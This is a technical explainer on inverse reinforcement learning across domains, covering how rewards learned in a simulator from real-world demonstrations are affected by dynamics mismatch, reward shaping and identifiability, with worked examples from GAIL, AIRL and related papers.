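# Inverse reinforcement learning across domains: learning a reward in simulation from real-world demonstrations

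## The setting: an expert in the real world, a learner in a simulator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward an agent is pursuing from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward (a number that scores each step) and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 1998, had models of human and animal behaviour in mind. Engineers took it up because many tasks are easier to perform than to score. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but must weigh that against the gaps in front and behind. Finding the weights takes trial and error, whereas recordings of drivers who merge well already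 exist. In a well-known early application, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight from recorded data, then used the resulting reward to train a physical helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

Learning from demonstrations is harder when the expert and the learner act in different environments. For example, a person might show a robot arm how to slide a block across a real table, and the arm might then practise in a physics simulator where the friction, masses and motor delays are all slightly wrong. The movements that worked on the table may not work in the simulator, so it is no longer obvious what the arm should learn from the demonstration.

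### States, policies and trajectories

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and the dynamics p(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. For the robot arm, the state might include the joint angles and the block's position, and the action might be a set of motor torques. Friction and mass appear only in the dynamics.

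A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, with a probability that Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as

P(τ) = p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ).

Each step multiplies a trajectory's probability by one factor from the physics and one from the agent, so the same policy yields different trajectories when the physics changes. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

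Many methods work with a summary of behaviour called the occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

Multiplying ρ by the reward and summing over all pairs gives the expected return. Under fixed dynamics, each policy has one occupancy measure and each valid occupancy measure belongs to one policy. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds its method on this fact. An occupancy measure is valid only if the visits to each state balance the visits that the dynamics send there, so a pattern of behaviour that an expert achieves on a real floor may be impossible in a simulator with different dynamics.

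### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

IRL starts with a set of demonstrations and a Markov decision process whose reward is missing, and looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations. Many rewards can explain them, including one that is zero everywhere. Before choosing among these rewards, a method needs a model of how the expert acts given a reward. A model that assumes the expert never makes mistakes fits people badly, because it assigns probability zero to any demonstration that contains one.

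The usual choice is a soft-optimal policy, which maximises return plus entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. It takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the immediate reward plus the reward and entropy expected afterwards. An action whose Q is one unit higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely, and worse actions remain possible.

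Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the approach its name and its central formula. Leaving out discounting, it reads

P(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)),

or in words, the dynamics times the exponential of the summed rewards. If the dynamics are deterministic, the first part only rules out impossible trajectories. Among the possible ones, equal rewards mean equal probabilities.

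Learning means finding the reward under which the demonstrations are most probable. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. The algorithm computes how a soft-optimal agent would behave under the current weights and counts the features this agent would collect. It raises the weight of any feature that the expert collected more of, lowers the others, and repeats until the counts agree. The expert's counts come from data, but the agent's come from planning or practice under assumed dynamics, so using a simulator for this step can affect the learned reward.

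Ziebart and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as a deterministic process with over 300,000 states and described each route by 22 features. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. They used one set of weights for many destinations, which is a limited form of transfer because the map stayed the same.

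For random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues offer the formula as an approximation that holds when randomness has little effect on behaviour. Otherwise it can be wrong. Suppose a safe action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 3 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The formula puts the probability of gambling at 52%, because it multiplies the weight of the lucky outcome by e³, as though the agent could choose that outcome. A soft-optimal agent compares the gamble's average of 0.3 with a certain 1, and gambles 33% of the time. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) adopts the causal framework but still uses the product formula for the trajectory distribution, although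 the formula matches that framework exactly only when the dynamics are deterministic.

### Copying actions and matching visits

If only the expert's behaviour is needed, a learner can try to copy it without learning a reward. Behavioural cloning does this by fitting a policy with supervised learning, using the demonstrated states as inputs and the expert's actions as outputs. The learner needs no practice, but it can drift away from the demonstrations. One wrong action takes it to a state that the expert never visited, where the policy has no examples to go on and makes further errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that small errors can compound exponentially even in a system that would settle down if left alone. The proof depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If the learner does know them, some procedures avoid the problem, though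 they may take too much computation to be practical.

Ho and Ermon's method, usually called GAIL, replaces the copying of single actions with the matching of whole occupancy measures. It repeats a cycle:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and generates trajectories.
2. A discriminator, which is a classifier that takes a state-action pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1, takes a training step towards separating the expert's pairs from the policy's.
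3. The discriminator's output becomes the reward. If D is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert, the reward is log D − log(1 − D).
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm moves the policy a limited distance towards higher reward.

*Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of imitation without access to the expert's actions, explains why this reward works. For a perfectly trained discriminator, the reward for a pair is the logarithm of a ratio, the expert's visits to that pair divided by the policy's. A pair that the expert visits three times as often as the policy has D = 0.75 and a reward of about 1.1, while a pair that the policy visits more often than the expert has a negative reward. The cycle therefore pushes the policy's occupancy measure towards the expert's. Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round and minimise log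 D as a cost, for the same purpose.

On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, regardless of the number of demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while behavioral cloning never got above 60%. Behavioral cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one simple reaching task.

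GAIL uses few demonstrations but a lot of practice. Ho and Ermon report that it needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from the true reward had taken. Its reward also fades as the policy succeeds. Once the policy visits state-action pairs as often as the expert does, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair, and the reward is zero everywhere. Fu and colleagues conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward to use in other environments. This is hardly a fault given Ho and Ermon's aim, which was to learn a policy.

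### Demonstration, training and deployment

One reason to use a simulator is that the learner needs a lot of practice. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Hetero-Domain*, argue that demonstrating a task takes less specialised knowledge in the real world than in a simulator, while trial and error on a real robot is expensive and can wreck the machine. Practice on hardware is still possible. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, learned each reward from five demonstrations and used the rewards to train a real arm to insert a peg, open a box and unscrew a bulb. But they too describe hardware safety and time as strict limits on how much interaction a method can use.

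The expert acts in the demonstration domain, and the learner practises in the training domain, usually a simulator. The finished policy has to work in the deployment domain, which may be either of these or a different one. A dynamics mismatch exists when two domains share their states, actions and task but differ in their transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a). Simulator error can cause a mismatch, but Burnwal and colleagues point out that two robots of the same make can also differ because of a mechanical fault, a low battery, a heavier load or a more slippery floor.

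Kang and colleagues call the real world the source domain and the simulator the target domain, but work on moving policies from simulation to reality commonly reverses these terms.

| Arrangement | Expert acts in | Reward learning happens in | Policy must work in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sim-to-real | no expert needed | nowhere: a programmer supplies the reward | the real world |
| Learn, then reuse | one environment | the same environment | another, with different dynamics |
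| Learn in the simulator | the real world | the simulator | the simulator, then usually the real world |
| Simulated expert | a simulator | a simulator | a real robot |

Fu and colleagues follow the "learn, then reuse" arrangement. Their learner practises where the expert acted, extracts a reward there, and trains a new policy on that reward after the dynamics have changed. If the expert acted in the real world, this requires the real-world practice that people hope to avoid. Kang and colleagues therefore learn the reward in the simulator, with a limited number of trials in the real world. This reduces real-world practice, but the expert and learner now act under different physics while the reward is being learned, so any comparison between them also reflects that difference. With a simulated expert, demonstrations are plentiful, and the difficulty comes at deployment, when the policy first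 encounters real physics.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which the "real world" is also simulated. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, it is a second simulated environment. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) includes a mismatch test in which the expert is a simulated cheetah with its torso cut to half the length. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) is motivated by humanoid robots that imitate people, but its tests change the link lengths and joint ranges of simulated bodies. Such tests allow exact scoring because the experimenters know the true reward. However, the experimenters also choose the differences they test, whereas a real robot may differ from its simulator in ways that nobody thought to model.

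Ordinary sim-to-real transfer is easier than cross-domain IRL in one respect, because the reward is given. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) formalises the transfer problem as two decision processes with the same states, actions and reward but different dynamics, where the goal is a policy that earns a high return in the real one. *World Translation* (2026) lists the common remedies. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy tolerates a range of conditions, though it then performs less well in any one of them. System identification tunes the simulator to measurements of the real system, but only within the simulator's existing structure. In IRL the reward must also be estimated, so when simulated behaviour differs from the expert's, the cause may be a poor policy, a wrong reward or wrong physics, and the demonstrations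 do not show which.

### Why a reward might carry over

The hope is that the task stays the same when the physics changes. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that a slight change in the environment, even in the noise of its transitions, can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward unaffected. In the block example, someone pushes the block to a mark on a rough real table. The same push on a slippery simulated table sends the block past the mark, but "block at the mark" still describes success, and a learner with that reward can find a gentler push by practice. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also presents IRL as generalising better than mimicking actions. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast between a reward and a cloned policy in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but say only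 that a reward can transfer "in principle".

Villin and colleagues also measure how well a learned reward transfers to new dynamics. Given a learned reward r and new dynamics P, they find the soft-optimal policy for r under P, score it on the expert's reward with entropy included, and subtract that score from the best possible under P. A reward is transferable if this loss is small, and they consider the worst case over a set of dynamics. Because the loss depends on r only through the policy it produces, r can have different values from the expert's reward and still have a small loss. Computing the loss requires the expert's reward, which is available when the experimenters wrote it themselves but not when the expert is a person.

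The argument assumes that the learner recovers the task itself. A driver who brakes early on a wet road may dislike braking late, or may know that wet roads are slippery. Only the dislike belongs in the reward. If the learner mistakes the driver's knowledge for a preference, the car will keep braking early on dry roads.

### Two aims

A method in this field may aim to recover the expert's reward or to reproduce the expert's behaviour. In a single domain the distinction makes little practical difference, and no experiment there will show whether a method that imitates the expert well has also learned the reward. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), showed that their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Ho and Ermon proved a related result,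 that if IRL can choose any reward without a penalty on its choice, a policy trained on the reward it finds has exactly the expert's occupancy measure.

When the simulator's dynamics differ from the real world's, recovering the expert's reward can conflict with reproducing the expert's behaviour. Suppose a person carrying a tray across a room walks around a wet patch on the floor, wanting to arrive quickly without spilling anything. The simulated floor is dry everywhere. A learner that recovers the person's reward perfectly and then practises in this simulator will walk straight across, while one that reproduces the person's path will go around even though nothing in the simulator makes that useful. Kang and colleagues instead build the measured difference in dynamics into the learned reward, which is then no longer the person's own.

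In the original room, the first learner slips and the second arrives safely. In a room with a dry floor, the first learner is faster, while the second makes an unnecessary detour. The right aim therefore depends on the deployment domain, which papers often don't specify. Kang and colleagues, for instance, expect the policy to move to the real world eventually, but treat that transfer as outside the scope of their work.

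## What demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward

Even infinitely many demonstrations cannot completely determine the expert's reward. Some of the ambiguity is trivial. Adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no decision in a task that never ends, and doubling every reward changes no decision if the expert always acts optimally. A less obvious ambiguity causes problems in new environments, and the key result about it comes from work on making reinforcement learning faster.

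### Potential shaping

A programmer who wants a robot to reach a distant goal may add small rewards for progress along the way. Such hints can backfire if the robot finds a way to collect them without ever reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of hint that is always safe. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward of each step:

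r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The optimal policy stays the same. To see why, add up the extra terms along a trajectory of n steps. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁), the second takes γΦ(s₁) away again, and so on, until only the two ends remain:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as the trajectory gets longer. The return of every trajectory starting in s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀). This means Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so the differences between the actions' Q-values stay the same. A soft-optimal agent chooses actions based on those differences, so its behaviour doesn't change.

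*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, conversely, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling can make the resulting policy suboptimal, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

### How much a known policy pins down

Suppose an observer has watched a soft-optimal expert for so long that the probability of every action in every state is known exactly, and so are the dynamics. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what the observer still cannot know. For a soft-optimal policy, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the reward and entropy that the expert can expect from state s onwards. Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V over next states, rearranging gives

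r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The observer knows π and p but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v can take V's place in the formula, and the soft-optimal policy for the resulting reward is exactly the one the observer saw. With this reward, Q(s, a) equals log π(a | s) + v(s). The soft value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over actions, which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function, and since that equation has only one solution, v is the value function for this reward.

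Two rewards built from different choices, v₁ and v₂, differ by a shaping term with Φ = v₂ − v₁, averaged over next states. Complete knowledge of a soft-optimal expert's policy therefore determines the reward only up to shaping. For example, an environment with 16 states and 4 actions has 64 unknown rewards, but the policy provides only 48 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves one unknown per state. Knowing the reward of one action in each state would determine the rest. Observing an expert with the same reward under a second, sufficiently different set of dynamics would determine the reward up to a constant.

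The expert's mistakes help identify the reward, because how often the expert takes one action rather than another reveals the gap in Q between them. An expert who never errs reveals which action is best but not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that every reward with the same optimal actions then remains possible, a much larger set than a soft-optimal expert leaves. They also point out that people are rarely perfectly optimal or noisy in exactly the way a model assumes, so the result for soft-optimal experts is close to a best case.

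A learner that stays in the same environment can use any reward in the set, because they all lead to the same behaviour there.

### Swapping the outcomes

The shaping theorem holds for any dynamics, provided that the shaping term uses the state the agent actually reaches. A reward of the form r(s, a) does not depend on that state, so its shaping term has to use an average of Φ over next states under the dynamics present during learning. When the dynamics change, that average is out of date. Fu and colleagues make this point in general terms, and a small example shows how bad the result can be.

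Let the discount factor γ = 0.9. From state A, action L leads to state X, where the reward is 1 per step forever, and action R leads to state Y, where the reward is always 0. The reward in A is also 0. The value of X is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so L has value 0.9 × 10 = 9 and R has value 0. The optimal value of A is therefore 9.

We shape this reward using the optimal value of each state as its potential. L gets 0 + 9 − 9 = 0, and R gets 0 + 0 − 9 = −9. A step in X gets 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, the same as a step in Y. A learner with the shaped reward correctly picks L. We then swap the outcomes, so that L leads to Y and R leads to X.

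| Action in A | Learned reward | Expert's return, original dynamics | Expert's return, swapped dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| R | −9 | 0 | 9 |

A learner with the learned reward still chooses L, which now earns 0 on the expert's reward, while a learner with the expert's reward switches to R and earns 9. The two rewards lead to the same decisions throughout the original environment, so this difference could not have been detected there.

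If the learner recomputed the shaping terms with the new next states, L would get −9 and R would get 0, so the choice would be right again. A possible fix is therefore to learn a reward that also depends on the next state. But L never led to Y in the original environment, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about the reward for that transition. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Only the average reward over next states affects behaviour, so the rewards of individual next states can vary as long as the average stays the same. A reward can fit the original environment perfectly and still have any average in the new one wherever the dynamics differ.

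The theorem covers even tiny differences in dynamics, though the rewards must then be extreme. Suppose an action leads to one state with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1, and the new dynamics change these probabilities to 0.89 and 0.11. The expected reward is 0 before the change and 1 after it only if the rewards for the two states are −10 and 90. A limit on the size of rewards would rule out most such cases when a simulator is only slightly wrong, but it would not help with the swap, where the transition from A to Y under L is entirely new.

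### What an unrestricted discriminator learns

The learned reward in the example may look contrived, but a common type of algorithm converges to it. Ho and Ermon's discriminator leaves no reward to reuse once the policy succeeds. Fu and colleagues avoid this in their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by building the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator. In its simplest version,

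D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

and training adjusts only f. The policy's reward, log D − log(1 − D), works out to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). Maximising it means maximising f plus entropy, so f plays the part of the reward function.

Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but here that requires exp f(s, a) to equal π(a | s), the expert's probability of taking action a in state s. So f(s, a) = log π(a | s). For a soft-optimal expert, this equals the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse an action is than the state's value. Setting v to zero everywhere in Cao and colleagues' formula gives the same reward. An agent with this reward gains nothing by planning ahead, because the immediate reward already includes all the later consequences an action had under the old dynamics.

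In state A, a soft-optimal expert would take L with probability about 0.9999. The discriminator's f would converge to −0.0001 for L and −9.0001 for R, which is practically the same as the shaped reward in the table.

Fu and colleagues tested this on randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. When f could depend on both state and action, their algorithm learned a shaped advantage. A new policy trained on that learned reward under redrawn transition probabilities did only slightly better than choosing actions at random. A version restricted to state-only rewards recovered the true reward and transferred perfectly. Redrawing every transition is a far bigger change than getting the friction of a table slightly wrong, so the experiment confirms that the failure happens but gives little indication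 of how large it would be in a typical simulator.

A discriminator's reward depends on the dynamics even though the discriminator receives no description of them. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, suggest that the network can internally predict the next state from the state and action, and base a shaping term on that prediction. They also describe a second problem, unrelated to shaping. The discriminator trains against a policy that keeps improving, and gradually loses the ability to recognise the poor policies it saw early on. A new policy trained from scratch starts out poor, so the final discriminator may reward it wrongly even if the dynamics are unchanged. Either problem could explain why a discriminator's reward fails in a new environment.

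### Choosing among the rewards that fit

A learner with no further information still has to act, even when several rewards fit the demonstrations. Most IRL algorithms in effect use whichever of these rewards their optimiser happens to reach. Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli have studied two ways to choose more deliberately, one based on the worst case and one on an average.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose deploying the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. A policy's loss under a given reward is how much less return it earns than the best policy for that reward in the new environment. Its worst-case loss is the largest loss under any reward that fits the demonstrations. If the assumptions about the expert are right, the expert's reward is one of those that fit, so the true loss cannot exceed the worst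 case. If the worst-case loss is still too large to accept, the demonstrations don't contain enough information for the purpose, and more feedback is needed.

This rule does fairly well on the swapped example. Suppose the learner knows only that L was optimal before the swap and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Always choosing L after the swap could lose as much as 10. Always choosing R could lose at most 2, because a reward for the action L itself is collected once, whereas a reward for X is collected at every later step. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss chooses R with probability 5/6 and can lose at most 1.67. Under the expert's actual reward it loses 1.5, compared with 9 for the learner that kept choosing L.

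The worst case depends heavily on the bound placed on rewards. Without a bound, it is infinite for every policy, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one bound to another. The calculation is also hard in general. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another under a person's unknown reward. It finds the largest and smallest differences allowed by any reward that fits the data and returns the midpoint. In their demonstration, six pieces of feedback from a simulated person left a range from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward that fits the data could have been off by 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't determine which policy the person preferred.

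The second approach, from *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), minimises the average loss over the rewards that fit the demonstrations. This is much easier to compute because a policy's return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the optimal policy for the average reward, called the centroid.

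The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some expert policies over others before any demonstrations are seen, because more of those rewards make the favoured policies optimal. They instead give equal weight to all rewards whose value and advantage functions stay within fixed bounds. Every deterministic policy then gets an equal share of the weight, and so does every soft-optimal policy that gives no action too small a probability. They note that this balance applies to the environment where the expert acted and may not hold in the new one.

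For a soft-optimal expert, the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations is log π(a | s), up to scale. Each of these rewards is log π plus terms in an arbitrary function v, and those terms cancel in the average because −v is allowed whenever v is. The average is therefore the advantage again, which is also the reward that AIRL's unrestricted discriminator finds. In the swapped example, an agent that optimizes this reward picks L and earns 0.

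An expert who is always optimal and never varies gives a different average reward. In each state the expert visited, the average is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others. In a state the expert never visited, each action's average reward is 1 divided by the number of actions. Suppose X and Y each offer two actions, both of which leave the state unchanged. After the swap, R is worth 9 and L is worth 5.5, so the learner correctly picks R. This is partly luck, because it happens only if the expert never entered Y. If the demonstrations had also covered Y, Y would give as much reward as X and the learner would go back to L.

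In the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the average reward is also optimal for the expert's reward. In a new environment, such a policy has the smallest average loss over the weighted set of rewards, but its loss under the expert's actual reward has no limit. Estimating the average requires only demonstrations, not a model of the dynamics. If a deterministic expert visits 100 states and each appears in at least a tenth of the trajectories, about 76 sufficiently long trajectories recover it exactly with 95% probability. Estimation takes more data when the expert is soft-optimal, especially in states where the expert rarely takes some action. The expert in the example would choose R about once in 8,100 visits to A.

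Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method on a ten-by-ten grid where the new environment reverses the arrow actions, so that "left" moves the agent right. The resulting policies closely resemble those that match the expert's occupancy measure as well as the new dynamics allow, which means they replay the expert's actions. Although the averaging method is meant to recover what the expert wants, it comes close to imitating the expert's behavior.

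Fu and colleagues reject the advantage as a reward for new environments, while Lazzati and Metelli defend it as the best choice on average. These positions are compatible because the average includes many rewards under which the expert likes pressing L for its own sake. Someone who knows nothing about the task has no grounds for dismissing those rewards. But a person sliding a block across a table almost certainly cares more about where it stops than about the exact push, and the averaging method cannot use that knowledge.

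## How errors in the simulator enter the inferred reward

So far the learner has known the dynamics under which the expert acted. A learner that has only a simulator must use the simulator's dynamics to explain behaviour produced under the real ones. If the simulator mispredicts where an action leads, the learner can make the expert's choices look sensible only by changing the reward it infers.

### The muddy short cut

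Suppose a person regularly walks across a field, and their only reward is −1 for each step. A detour around the edge takes 2 steps. A short cut through mud takes 4 steps in reality but only 1 in the simulator, which models the mud as firm ground. Without discounting, the real return is −2 for the detour and −4 for the short cut, so a soft-optimal walker chooses the detour with odds of e², or about 7 to 1.

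In the simulator, the short cut is worth −1 and the detour −2, so a walker with the same reward would prefer the short cut by odds of e to 1. The demonstrations show a clear preference for the detour, by odds of e² to 1. The learner treats the simulator's physics as fixed, so it has to adjust the reward, for example by adding a term m for crossing mud. Matching the observed odds requires −2 − (−1 + m) = 2, so m = −3.

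| Where, and with which reward | Detour | Short cut | Odds for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality, expert's reward | −2 | −4 | e² |
| Simulator, expert's reward | −2 | −1 | 1/e |
| Simulator, learned reward | −2 | −4 | e² |
| Reality, learned reward | −2 | −7 | e⁵ |

With this penalty the learner reproduces the walker's behaviour exactly, but the walker never disliked mud. The −3 makes up for the three steps missing from the simulator. If an engineer reuses the reward in reality, the short cut incurs both the extra steps and the penalty, and the odds for the detour rise to e⁵, about 148 to 1. This assumes the penalty applies once per crossing. A state-only reward would apply it to each of the four steps in the real crossing, raising the odds to e¹⁴, more than a million to one.

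A test in the same field would not reveal the mistake. The detour is quicker there, so the learner's exaggerated dislike of mud saves time. The learner needs 2.01 steps on average and the walker 2.24. The error matters once circumstances change. For example, if a fallen tree lengthens the detour to 5 steps, the walker will favor the mud by odds of e to 1, while the learner will still favor the detour by odds of e² to 1.

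A simulator can also err in the other direction. If simulated mud took 6 steps to cross, the learner would infer a bonus of 2 for walking through it. With that reward, it would choose each route half the time in the real world.

The formula that Cao and colleagues derived for a soft-optimal expert shows the general pattern. A learner in a simulator puts the simulated dynamics p̂ into it in place of the real p. If v is the expert's true value function, the learned reward r̂ differs from the expert's reward r by

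r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) = γ Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)] v(s′).

The right-hand side is the discounted value of the state the action actually leads to, minus that of the state it leads to in the simulator. If an action turns out worse in reality than in the simulator, its inferred reward is lower by exactly this difference. If the simulator confuses two next states that are equally good for the expert, the inferred reward is unaffected.

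### Visits that the simulator cannot reproduce

The mud penalty at least let the learner reproduce the walker's behaviour, but sometimes no reward can do that. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that receives only the expert's state occupancy measure. The learner looks for the highest-entropy policy among those that match this occupancy in the simulator. The reward consists of one weight per state, and training adjusts these weights until the occupancies match.

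The learner ignores the expert's actions because the right action depends on the dynamics. Matching the expert's visits to state-action pairs would force the learner to use the expert's policy, which generally visits different states under different dynamics.

Matching states also causes a problem, as a small example from the same paper shows. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state, worth 1 per step forever, and a second action leads to a bad state, worth −1 per step forever. In reality the first action slips 5% of the time and leads to the bad state, but in the simulator it never slips. The expert always chooses the first action and still ends up in the bad state 5% of the time. To match those visits in the simulator, the learner has to choose the second action 5% of the time, even though the expert never does.

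If actions sometimes slip in the simulator but never in reality, the expert always reaches the good state, while no policy in the simulator reaches it more than 95% of the time. The learner therefore always visits the good state less often than the expert, and every round of training raises that state's reward again. The reward never converges, so its final size depends on when training stops.

Viano and colleagues test whether a match exists by treating the probability of each action in each state as an unknown. For every state, the visits arriving under the simulator's dynamics must add up to the expert's visits, and the action probabilities must add up to 1. With n states, this gives 2n linear equations. They have a solution exactly when adding the required totals to the coefficient matrix as an extra column doesn't change its rank (its number of independent rows).

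The test can rule out a match but cannot confirm one, because the equations allow negative probabilities. In the slippery simulator, the equations have a solution that gives the first action a "probability" of 1.053 and the second −0.053, so the test passes even though no policy matches. The paper also gives a simpler sufficient condition, that all 2n rows be linearly independent, but this can never hold because the flow rows add up to a weighted sum of the other rows.

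### How large the loss can be

If a match does exist, the main theorem limits what the learner can lose:

loss ≤ γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × d.

Here R_max is the largest absolute value of the expert's reward, and d is the ℓ1 distance between the two sets of dynamics. For each action in each state, the absolute differences in the probability of every next state are added up, and d is the largest of these sums. It ranges from 0 to 2. A 5% slip gives d = 0.1, because one state loses 5% of the probability and another gains it.

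The loss is the gap in simulator performance, measured by the expert's reward, between this learner and one whose demonstrations came from the simulator. The bound therefore does not apply to the policy's performance in the real world.

A learner that matches an optimal expert's visits gets the same return as the expert got in the real environment, while a learner given demonstrations from the simulator gets the best return possible in the simulator. The loss is therefore the difference between the best returns in the two environments, and the proof bounds this difference with an existing theorem.

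With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and d = 0.1, the bound is 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9, and the largest possible return is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The theorem therefore does not rule out the learner losing 90% of the largest possible return, even if the simulator gets only 5% of outcomes wrong.

The bound is so large because the formula squares 1/(1 − γ). One factor accounts for an error at every step, and the other accounts for each error affecting all later steps. Few real mismatches have both effects. The table compares four cases with the same distance of 0.1. In the first and third, the expert starts in a state worth 1 per step and tries to stay there. The second is the example from Viano and colleagues. In these three cases the simulator never slips, but it has an action that leads to the bad state, so a match exists.

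| What goes wrong in reality | Learner's loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| A 5% slip at every step, into a state worth −1 forever | 6.2 | 9 |
| A 5% slip at the first step only, into a state worth −1 forever | 0.9 | 9 |
| A 5% slip at every step, into a state worth −1 for one step | 0.86 | 9 |
| A 5% slip in a place that the best policy avoids in both environments | 0 | 9 |

A bound is tight if the loss in some case comes arbitrarily close to it. The first case does this as the mismatch shrinks. At a distance of 0.01, the loss is 0.86 and the bound is 0.90. So no smaller bound that uses only γ, R_max and d could hold in every case. But for most environments the formula greatly overstates the loss, because it doesn't account for whether a slip matters or whether the agent can recover. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight based on the second case, where the loss grows in proportion to the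 distance but is only a tenth of the bound.

They suggest using the theorem to work out how accurate a simulator needs to be. In this setting, the distance would have to be about 0.011 or less to guarantee a loss of at most 1, so the simulator could misplace only about half a percent of the probability. With γ = 0.99, the largest return is 100, and the distance would have to be about 0.001 or less to guarantee a loss of at most 10. If the expert is soft-optimal, the bound gains another term, which grows with the square root of the distance. With four actions and the original numbers, that term alone is over 900.

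The ℓ1 distance is also poorly suited to robotics. Suppose a real block always stops at one exact position, and the simulated block always stops a millimetre further on. The two distributions put all their probability on different states, so the distance is 2, the same as if the simulated block had fallen off the table.

### Tiny errors and very different rewards

A learner can earn a good return in the simulator with a reward that is very different from the expert's. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how much the two rewards can differ when the learner's model of the expert or the environment is slightly wrong.

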